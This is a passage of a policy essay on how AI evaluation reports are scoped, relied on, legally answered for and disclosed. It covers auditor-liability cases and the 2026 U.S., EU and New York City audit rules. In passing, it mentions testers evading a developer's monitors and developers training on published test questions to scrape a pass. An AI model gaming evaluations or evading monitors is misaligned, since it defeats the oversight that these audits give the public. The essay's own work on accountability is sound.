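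The new sentence makes the software look much worse. The familiar figure of 2 in 4,000 included 3,000 records that listed no allergy. In the 1,000 that did, the software left it out 1 time in 500, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 140. A hospital that will accept fewer than 1 omission in 1,000 can now see that the test doesn't show the software meets that standard. With only 2 omissions, the laboratory would have needed more than 7,200 records that listed an allergy to bring the upper limit below 1 in 1,000. A clinic whose doctors always read the full record might still be satisfied.

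### Naming the people who may rely on the report

Accountants have established ways of deciding who a report is for. A SOC 2 report covers how a company protects customer data. The fuller type describes the company's systems, the auditor's tests of controls over a period of months, and the results. Its use is restricted to the company, its customers and other specified parties who know enough to interpret it, though possible customers can often get a copy if they sign a non-disclosure agreement. A SOC 3 report covers similar topics but is for general use, so the company can put it on its website. It contains the auditor's opinion without the detailed tests and results.

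The public therefore gets a conclusion without most of the evidence, much like readers of METR's redacted study of Anthropic. Unlike those readers, a serious customer can ask for the SOC 2 report. The laboratory could do the same by publishing a short report and giving hospitals the full one under a non-disclosure agreement. Brundage and colleagues propose giving full audit reports to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators, while other readers may get summaries or redacted versions. The hospital would be better off with the SOC 2 arrangement, because it has a decision to make and staff who can read the tests.

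An auditor who adds a notice restricting a report's use is warning other readers that they didn't have those readers' needs in mind and haven't accepted responsibility to them, though the notice doesn't change the evidence in the report.

The accountants' standard ISAE 3000 uses the term "intended users" for the people an evaluator expects to use its report. They can include people the report isn't addressed to. If the evaluator can't identify every likely reader, it can name the main groups with common interests. The laboratory might write: "This report is for hospitals deciding whether to use version 3.2 in departments where a clinician can also see the full record."

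This sentence would do two things that "for all interested stakeholders" does not do well. On the assurance view of testimony, it would make such a hospital an addressee rather than an overhearer. It would also warn a department that the laboratory's verdict may not hold there if its staff see only the summaries.

### Outsiders who relied on an audit and lost money

Naming intended users can also have legal consequences. When someone loses money by relying on a careless audit they didn't commission, courts often ask whom the auditor meant to inform.

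Cardozo (1931) answered for New York's highest court in *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*. The accounting firm Touche, Niven & Co. had audited a rubber importer, Fred Stern & Co., and supplied 32 certified copies of its balance sheet. The accountants knew that Stern would show the copies to lenders and others, but didn't know which ones. The balance sheet showed a net worth of over $1 million, although Stern was insolvent. A Stern employee had added about $707,000 of fictitious sales to the ledger, and the 17 invoices behind them would have looked suspicious at a glance. The accountants had sampled about 200 invoices, but didn't claim that the sample included any of the 17. Ultramares lent Stern money relying on a certified copy and lost much of it when Stern went bankrupt. A jury awarded Ultramares about $187,600 for negligence.

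The court overturned the award, holding that the accountants owed Ultramares a duty to avoid fraud but no duty to take care. Otherwise, Cardozo wrote, a careless slip might expose them to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He contrasted the case with *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922), in which a seller of beans had asked public weighers to certify the weight and give the buyer a copy. The weighers had to compensate the buyer for their mistake because informing him was the purpose of the job, whereas Stern's audit was mainly for Stern's own use.

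Ultramares also alleged fraud, and the court sent that claim back for trial. The accountants had certified, as a fact within their own knowledge, that the balance sheet matched Stern's books, and a jury could find that they hadn't checked. So even under this restrictive rule, a laboratory that writes "we checked all 4,000 summaries" without having done so may be liable to readers it expected its client to show the report to.

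In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), the House of Lords opened the way to claims in England for careless statements. An advertising agency was booking advertisements for a client, Easipower, and would have to pay for them if Easipower didn't. The agency's bank asked Easipower's bankers, Heller, about the company's finances. Heller gave a favourable reply but stated that it was "without responsibility". Easipower failed, and the agency lost about £17,000. The judges accepted that someone who takes responsibility for giving skilled advice can owe a duty of care to a person who relies on it, even without a contract. The agency still lost its case because Heller had disclaimed responsibility.

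A disclaimer doesn't always prevent liability. In *Smith v Eric S. Bush*, a surveyor valued a modest house for a mortgage lender, knowing that the buyer would probably rely on the valuation. The House of Lords held the surveyor liable to the buyer and found the disclaimer unreasonable under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977.

In *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords considered an investor's claim against a company's auditors. Caparo took over Fidelity, a maker of electrical equipment, in 1984 and later claimed to have relied on accounts that Touche Ross had audited. The accounts showed a profit of about £1.3 million, but Caparo alleged that Fidelity had actually lost over £400,000. It argued that the auditors should have foreseen a takeover bid because Fidelity's share price had fallen from 143p to 75p in about a month. The judges had to decide only whether the auditors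 would owe Caparo a duty of care if all this were true, so they did not decide whether the audit was careless.

The House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no such duty, either as an outside investor or as a shareholder buying more shares. The auditors would have been liable only if they had given the statement to a known recipient for a specific purpose they were aware of, and the recipient had relied on it for that purpose. The law required audits so that shareholders could exercise their collective rights at general meetings. That purpose did not include helping people choose investments, even if the auditors could foresee that some would use the accounts this way.

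Section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American law by the American Law Institute, is somewhat more generous to readers than *Ultramares*. It covers people who, in the course of their business or profession, carelessly supply false information to guide others in business. They are liable to a limited group whom they intend to inform, or know their client intends to inform, for losses in the kind of transaction they had in mind or a substantially similar one. They needn't know every member's name. The Restatement isn't binding, but courts in many states follow this section.

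The hospital's chances of recovering money from a careless laboratory would therefore depend heavily on what the laboratory knew. The table simplifies the law and assumes there is no disclaimer.

| How the hospital came to rely on the report | *Ultramares* | Section 552 | *Caparo* |
|---|---|---|---|
| It found the report on a public website | No claim | Probably no claim | Probably no claim |
| The laboratory knew the company would show the report to a few hospitals considering this software | Doubtful | Probably a claim | Possibly a claim |
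| The laboratory wrote the report for this hospital's decision, at the company's request | Probably a claim, as in *Glanzer* | A claim | A claim |

These rules concern financial loss, and courts are often more willing to allow claims for physical injury. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), a California appeals court let a woman sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped in new shoes that carried the magazine's seal of approval. A patient who suffers anaphylactic shock might therefore have a better claim against the laboratory than a hospital that only wasted money.

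Courts have not settled how far these rules apply to AI evaluators. The cases above involved accountants, weighers, bankers, a surveyor and a magazine publisher. Section 552 covers information supplied in the course of a profession, so it seems broad enough to include a laboratory that sells AI tests, and perhaps a nonprofit that doesn't charge. If a statute requires an AI audit, *Caparo* suggests that an English court would look at the audit's purpose. Lawmakers who want customers to be able to sue over a careless audit should therefore say so explicitly.

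### How much evaluators should owe outsiders

Wider liability would make the laboratory accountable to the people harmed by a mistake in the company's favor, as well as to the company. Cardozo objected that an auditor with a duty to investors might have to be suspicious of its own client, but for the hospital that suspicion is a good reason to have the duty.

But the cost to the evaluator can be large. Suppose the laboratory earns £40,000 for the test, and there is a 1% chance that it makes a careless mistake for which each hospital that relied on the report could claim £2 million. If 100 hospitals rely on it, the expected cost of claims is £2 million, or 50 times the fee. If only five named hospitals can claim, the expected cost is £100,000, which is still more than the fee. With a total cap of £1 million, it is at most £10,000, which the laboratory could insure against or add to its price.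 An evaluator like METR, which took no payment from OpenAI or Anthropic for recent assessments, has no fee to which it could add this cost.

An evaluator that can't bear the risk may stop publishing, stop testing, or write less informative reports. A nervous lawyer might delete the count of omissions, because someone could later prove it wrong, and keep "in our opinion, the software performed satisfactorily". A rule meant to protect the hospital would then deprive it of the most useful part of the report.

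In *Rosenblum v. Adler* (1983), New Jersey's supreme court allowed claims against financial auditors by people they could reasonably have foreseen receiving the accounts from the company for a proper business purpose. The legislature narrowed the rule in 1995. This shows that a broad duty can be politically hard to sustain, but not that it made audits worse or scarcer.

Brundage and colleagues recommend "targeted safe harbors", which would give auditors some legal protection if they act in good faith and follow established best practices. They also want to avoid a liability gap, where injured people have nobody to hold responsible. If evaluators and developers alone wrote the best practices, they could set a standard that protects evaluators whose work is of little use to anyone else.

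A limited duty seems better than either extreme. The laboratory could accept responsibility to named users, up to a stated amount, for the facts it claims to have established itself. Readers would judge its broader opinions for themselves, but it would still be liable for fraud. This would give the laboratory a reason to count carefully without making it responsible for every hospital's decision to buy.

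Even under current law, the hospital could ask the laboratory for a reliance letter before buying the software. Surveyors and accountants sometimes sign these letters, which extend their duty of care to a named third party, often for a fee and with a cap on liability. The laboratory may refuse only because its insurer won't allow it, so the hospital should ask why before treating a refusal as a bad sign about the test.

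## Deciding by rule who may see what

The laboratory can refuse to sign a reliance letter, and the company can refuse to hand over the test log. Unless the hospital is an important customer, it may have to accept both refusals. A lawmaker can give organizations like the hospital a legal right to both the letter and the log. That takes several decisions, and a poor choice on one can undo the benefit of good choices on the others.

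### The decisions, in order

The lawmaker first has to decide whether an audit is compulsory. Compulsory audits produce reports, and they also let buyers learn something from a company's silence. In Milgrom's model, buyers treat a missing result as bad news only if they know the seller has one, and they can know this if the law requires a named company to be audited. A legal duty works badly if companies can decide for themselves whether it covers them.

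The lawmaker chooses who receives the full report. If only the audited company does, nobody else can compare the public version with the original. If the auditor sends the report to a regulator and the company at the same time, the company has less chance to negotiate changes first.

The public may get the whole report, a redacted copy, a summary, or just the news that an audit took place. Unless the whole report is published, someone has to choose what to withhold, and lawmakers can let someone else overrule that choice. In private contracts, the developer usually makes the choice and the evaluator can at most object.

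Publication also needs a deadline. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about three months after METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, so a report that takes a year may describe a model that many customers have stopped using. Finally, the lawmaker can require someone to tell a report's readers if it contains a mistake or goes out of date.

### The case for publishing the whole report

An auditor can't predict what every reader needs. The laboratory's "2 omissions in 4,000 summaries" looked different once readers could see that only 1,000 of the records listed an allergy. A summary written for the company might easily have left out that number without meaning to deceive anyone.

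Publication also lets people other than the client complain about mistakes. If academics, competitors and patients' groups can read the report, some of them will look for mistakes that flatter the client, and an auditor who expects this has a reason to avoid such mistakes. The public can also judge the regulator, which might otherwise ignore a damning report.

Rules about who may see an evaluation help people without bargaining power the most. A hospital may be able to read the full report if it signs a non-disclosure agreement, but a rejected job applicant will rarely get that offer.

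### The case against

A report that explains how testers got past a developer's monitors could help someone else do the same. This is a strong reason to withhold methods and examples, but a much weaker one to withhold results. An attacker who reads that the monitors missed 12 of 50 attempts learns that it is worth trying, but not how to succeed.

Developers also have trade secrets. If everything an auditor saw became public, developers would show auditors as little as possible, and the public might get complete reports that cover very little. This is a good argument for letting developers redact some material, but it doesn't follow that they should make the final decision about what counts as a secret.

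Publication can also help companies game tests. Developers can train on published questions, and anyone who knows the exact pass mark can aim for a result that barely passes, as Gujarat's auditors did when they reported pollution just under the legal limit. Evaluators can limit this by publishing old questions and keeping a fresh set secret. The pass mark should still be public, because readers can't interpret a pass without it.

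The last objection is that people are less candid when they expect strangers to read their words. An engineer may tell an auditor less, or stop writing down doubts that an auditor might find. American aviation deals with this problem through a NASA system in which pilots confidentially report their own mistakes. NASA publishes reports after removing details that would identify people. This example supports concealing people's identities more than concealing what they said.

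### O'Neill on transparency

The philosopher Onora O'Neill raised a different doubt in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*. She argued that transparency removes secrecy but not necessarily deception, which damages trust more. An organisation can publish so much material that readers cannot tell what is important or true. People may also write evasively if they know that everything they write will become public.

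O'Neill wants well-placed trust, not simply more trust. This means trusting people who deserve it and refusing to trust those who don't. To do that, readers need information they can understand and can either check or ask about, with someone able to answer. A developer that publishes 300 pages of benchmark scores may still give a patient no way to decide whether the developer deserves trust.

This is a good argument against treating publication as enough, but not for secrecy. A patient can't assess a table of omission rates, but a pharmacist or a journalist can, and the patient may have reasons to trust one of them. So publishing material that most people can't follow can lead to well-placed trust, as long as some competent person with no stake in the result reads it. O'Neill's worry is most serious when no such person reads the material, or when the published version leaves out what an expert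 would need.

The new Illinois law requires large developers to publish safety plans. The law firm Akerman calls this duty "buyer beware", because it leaves the public and others to judge for themselves. California and New York already had similar duties but, according to Akerman, no clear way to check that a developer follows its plan. The compulsory audit in the Illinois law is meant to provide that check.

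### Tiered disclosure and its critics

A common compromise is to give different readers different amounts of detail. The regulator might get everything, the hospital a detailed report under a non-disclosure agreement, and the public a few pages. The Canadian guidance for evaluators uses such tiers, as do accountants with their SOC 2 and SOC 3 reports. Tiers partly answer O'Neill, since each group can receive what it is able to assess. They also let fewer people see dangerous details.

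Critics can point out that everyone in the lower tiers depends on the top tier to act. American bank examiners' findings are confidential, partly because publishing a warning could start a run on the bank. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The supervisors didn't get the problems fixed in time, and depositors who might have moved their money didn't know about the warnings.

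Another criticism is that readers in a lower tier can't tell whether their version is a fair account of the one above. The law could fix this by requiring the auditor to sign the public version as well as the full report, and to state that nothing left out of the public version would materially change a reader's view of the conclusions. If the auditor couldn't honestly sign, the public version would have to say so. The developer wouldn't have to reveal any secrets.

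### The rules in late 2026

The main American state laws on frontier AI share a template, which requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they handle catastrophic risks. Illinois adopted it after California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois also requires an audit, which California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as amended, do not.

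The table compares four schemes. The column on the proposed federal FRONTIER Act covers only its licensed verifiers, which would assess the very largest developers.

| Decision | EU AI Act and code of practice | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act (a bill) | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is outside scrutiny compulsory? | Usually, for developers that sign the code | Yes, every year from 2028 | Yes, with a report at least every six months | No |
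| Who gets the full report? | The EU's AI Office gets the developer's own report | The developer | The developer and the Commerce Department, at the same time | No rule |
| What does the public see? | A summary, where it is needed to assess or reduce risk | A summary and a redacted report | A summary and a redacted report | No individual audit has to be public |
| Who redacts? | The developer | The developer | The developer | The verifier, in a yearly report on its methods |
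| Who reviews redactions? | Nobody named, but the AI Office has the original | Nobody named | The Under Secretary of Commerce, if an official asks | Nobody named |
| How soon is it public? | No fixed date | 30 days after the developer receives it | 30 days after the developer receives it | No rule |
| How does a correction reach readers? | The developer updates its report, and the summary where needed | No rule | The verifier tells the government and the developer within seven days, but not the public | No rule |

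### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the findings, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. That wording may not cover a joint business group like the one Anthropic and Accenture run. The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but it can require auditors to read them on its premises without taking notes.

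The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied with the Act's requirements, which include publishing a risk framework and following it. A developer with an undemanding framework could therefore pass while its models remained dangerous. But the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, disclose conflicts of interest among the audit staff, and describe the audit method and the kind of information the staff saw. Most of the reports that Staufer and colleagues reviewed contained less than this about the circumstances of the evaluation.

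Under the Illinois act, the developer sends the redacted report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If they ask for access to the auditor's report, the developer may still redact it. But the act exempts unredacted copies in their possession from freedom of information requests, so legislators evidently thought officials might obtain one some other way.

The developer must describe and justify its redactions, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. The state can sue if the attorney general thinks a redaction breaks the rules, but the attorney general may have to form that suspicion without having seen the redacted passage. The penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, less than 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue. Members of the public can't sue under the act.

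The act makes a missing audit report much easier to notice. From 2027, large developers must file a yearly disclosure statement, and the agency will publish a list of those that have filed. Anyone can use the list to work out which companies owe an audit report. They may have to wait to tell whether one is missing, however, because the 30 days start when the developer receives the report, and the act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish it.

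### The federal bill

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would require two kinds of audit. The first is a yearly compliance audit, much like the one in Illinois, for developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and earned more than $50 million. For the second, developers that have spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion would have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether their precautions are adequate, including those for models they use only internally.

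This second question is much more useful to outsiders. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill partly because verifiers would assess whether a developer's framework would reduce catastrophic risk if the developer followed it properly. He also likes that the bill doesn't set detailed technical standards, so methods can change as models do. But this flexibility means readers would need to know each verifier's standard before they could compare two reports.

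Verifiers would have better incentives than the old Gujarat auditors. Under the bill, the government would revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable precautions, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended adequate fixes. But the bill would also protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so they would answer mainly to the government.

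Each report would have to describe any important limit on the verifier's access, and its lead assessor would have to certify that it omits nothing material. If the Under Secretary, the attorney general or a participating state attorney general thinks a redaction goes too far, the Under Secretary must review it within 30 days and may read the original. Readers and verifiers have no right to request a review. The bill doesn't apply this procedure to the yearly compliance audit. For that audit, one clause gives officials only a redacted report, while another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions.

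The bill's worst gap for outsiders is that it doesn't require corrections to be published. A verifier that concludes an earlier favourable finding no longer holds has seven days to tell the government and the developer, but the duty to publish covers only the regular reports. A customer could therefore go on relying on the old finding for about six months, until the next regular report. The drafters could fix this by adding supplemental reports to the publication clause, or at least requiring a notice on the page that carries the old report.

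The bill may not become law in this form. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred it to committee on 23 July. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the introduced version would bar states from imposing new third-party audit duties on developers, which could displace the Illinois audit. In November, Lori Trahan, a sponsor, outlined a revision that would keep state laws with stronger protections, but she hasn't yet published the text.

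Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that a new Congress, with Democratic majorities in both houses, meets in January. Any bill that hasn't passed by then has to start again. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) describes a debate at which two of the three panellists doubted that a comprehensive federal law would pass within a year.

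### California, New York and Europe

California passed two laws about auditors in September 2026. One of them, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), lets a state agency designate independent verification organisations, but no developer has to hire one. Each verifier reports once a year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes to its governance or funding that affect its independence. It doesn't have to publish what it found at any company. The agency must state on its website that the scheme does not endorse any AI system, but a buyer who sees only a company's advertisement may never read that.

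The other law is more helpful for judging an auditor. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California will have a public register of AI auditors by 2029, and only registered auditors will be allowed to sell the audits the law covers. Auditors will have to meet independence standards, and members of the public will be able to report misconduct, an option few AI evaluators offer now. The auditor gives its report to the company it audited, and the digest mentions no duty to publish it.

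New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will give readers a developer's account of its own precautions, with the developer's redactions, but no auditor's opinion on whether the account is true. A false statement can bring a penalty, which gives readers some reason to believe the account.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks. Its code of practice, published in 2025, explains how developers can show that they comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter normally have to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. These developers also give the AI Office, part of the European Commission, a report on each model around the time of its release, and can generally redact it only where national security law requires.

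The EU thus lets its regulator see far more than Illinois does, but lets the public see somewhat less. The AI Office can also test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and the Commission can fine developers. An outsider in Europe therefore has to rely mainly on the AI Office. That may be reasonable, but it would be easier to justify if the office regularly published what it had checked and what it had made developers change.

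### Voluntary promises and a secret standard

The six companies promised in the White House accord to work with an outside auditor, but the promise is voluntary, so a hospital or insurer can't use it to demand the auditor's findings. A company that broke its promise would risk embarrassment only if outsiders found out.

A separate, voluntary federal scheme for reviewing models before release raises a more basic problem. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish the framework for these reviews and that only participating companies would know the details. The advocacy groups' *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) asked the president to release it.

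Their request is reasonable even if one accepts every argument for keeping individual reports confidential. If the standard is secret, learning that a model met it is almost useless to outsiders, because they can't tell whether the standard concerns weapons, cyberattacks or something else. The government could publicly describe the questions and pass marks in general terms and still keep dangerous test material secret.

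### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has already tried compulsory publication. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, applies to employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or employees seeking promotion. An independent auditor must check the tool for bias within the year before the employer uses it. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool.

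The summary contains impact ratios, which compare how often the tool selects people from different groups. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city's law sets no pass mark, but applicants and their lawyers can apply their own to the numbers.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues report that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%). Nearly all the audits reported ratios above 0.8.

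The researchers explain that outsiders cannot tell whether the other 373 employers were breaking the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Each employer decides whether that describes its own hiring. A missing report may mean that the employer has no such tool, has one that it considers exempt, or is ignoring the law.

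This is the situation in Dye's model, where a seller with bad news can hide among sellers that have no news. It could also explain the good ratios, because an employer with a poor result can reconsider whether the law applies to it, or stop using the tool. The published audits are therefore weak evidence about hiring tools in general, even if each one is accurate.

Enforcement didn't fill the gap. In December 2025, New York's state comptroller published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. It checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The auditors also made test calls about these tools to the city's helpline, and operators misdirected three-quarters of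 them.

The small number of complaints is not reassuring, because a rejected applicant who never learns that a tool was involved would not know to complain. The law depended on outsiders to notice violations, but they could not do this without knowing whether an employer was covered, and that information was kept from them.

### The platform audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act avoids that mistake. The law firm Cooley (2026) compares the Illinois audit with the audits the Act requires. The Act covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Commission publishes a list of them. Each must pay for a yearly independent audit of whether it meets its duties, such as assessing and reducing the risks its service creates. The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative.

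The platform must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, along with its own risk assessment and its response to the auditor's recommendations. If it rejects a recommendation, it has to explain why. It can remove confidential or dangerous material from the public version, but it must send regulators the complete documents and its reasons for each removal.

Platforms published the first of these reports in late 2024. The reports gave the auditors' conclusions, including unfavourable ones, on individual duties, which is far more than most New York employers produced. They were less useful on the hardest questions. The Act requires measures against risk to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", but auditors had few agreed benchmarks for judging this and relied partly on definitions and benchmarks that the platforms supplied. Some auditors also declined to reach conclusions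 about duties that the Commission was already investigating, although readers had particular reason to want an opinion on those.

The Commission issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million. The fine followed the Commission's own investigation, which it had opened about a year before the first audits appeared, so the audits shouldn't get credit for it. But a regulator with the complete reports can use them to decide what to investigate next.

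The same lack of benchmarks could weaken AI audits. At the debate Keith describes, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, argued that lawmakers should first define what an audit would measure and against which standards. Industry has an interest in delay, but the experience with platforms supports him on this point. An auditor who has to use the company's own standard can tell readers only that the company did what it considered sufficient.

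### Which rules give outsiders usable reasons

An audit law helps outsiders if they can find out which companies owe a report, what the auditor tested and against what standard, and whether someone independent of the company has compared the public version with the original. The Digital Services Act meets the first and third conditions reasonably well but falls short on the standard. The Illinois law will meet the first and partly meet the second. The federal bill would come closest to meeting all three for the largest developers, but it has no provision for corrections, so a reader could never be sure a published finding still held.

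Other designs mostly produce the appearance of scrutiny, and the public may be unable to tell a careful company from a careless one. Under SB 813, a company could hire a state-designated verifier, keep the report to itself and advertise that it was audited. The secret federal framework would let a company announce that the government had reviewed its model, without outsiders knowing what the review covered. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish actual figures, but an employer with bad ones can often avoid publishing without anyone being able to tell.

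Illinois could improve its law with three small changes before the first audits in 2028. It could have the auditor send the unredacted report straight to the attorney general, require the auditor to sign the public version, and require developers to post a dated notice when an auditor withdraws a finding. Developers would keep the same right to protect trade secrets and dangerous details, but the auditor and the attorney general could check their redactions.

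The hospital couldn't learn from any of this how often its software omits an allergy. These frontier AI laws concern catastrophic risks from the largest models, and the hospital's supplier probably didn't train one. The hospital would gain more from a rule requiring every medical software supplier to publish, for each test it commissioned, the version tested, the number of records that listed an allergy and the number of omissions.
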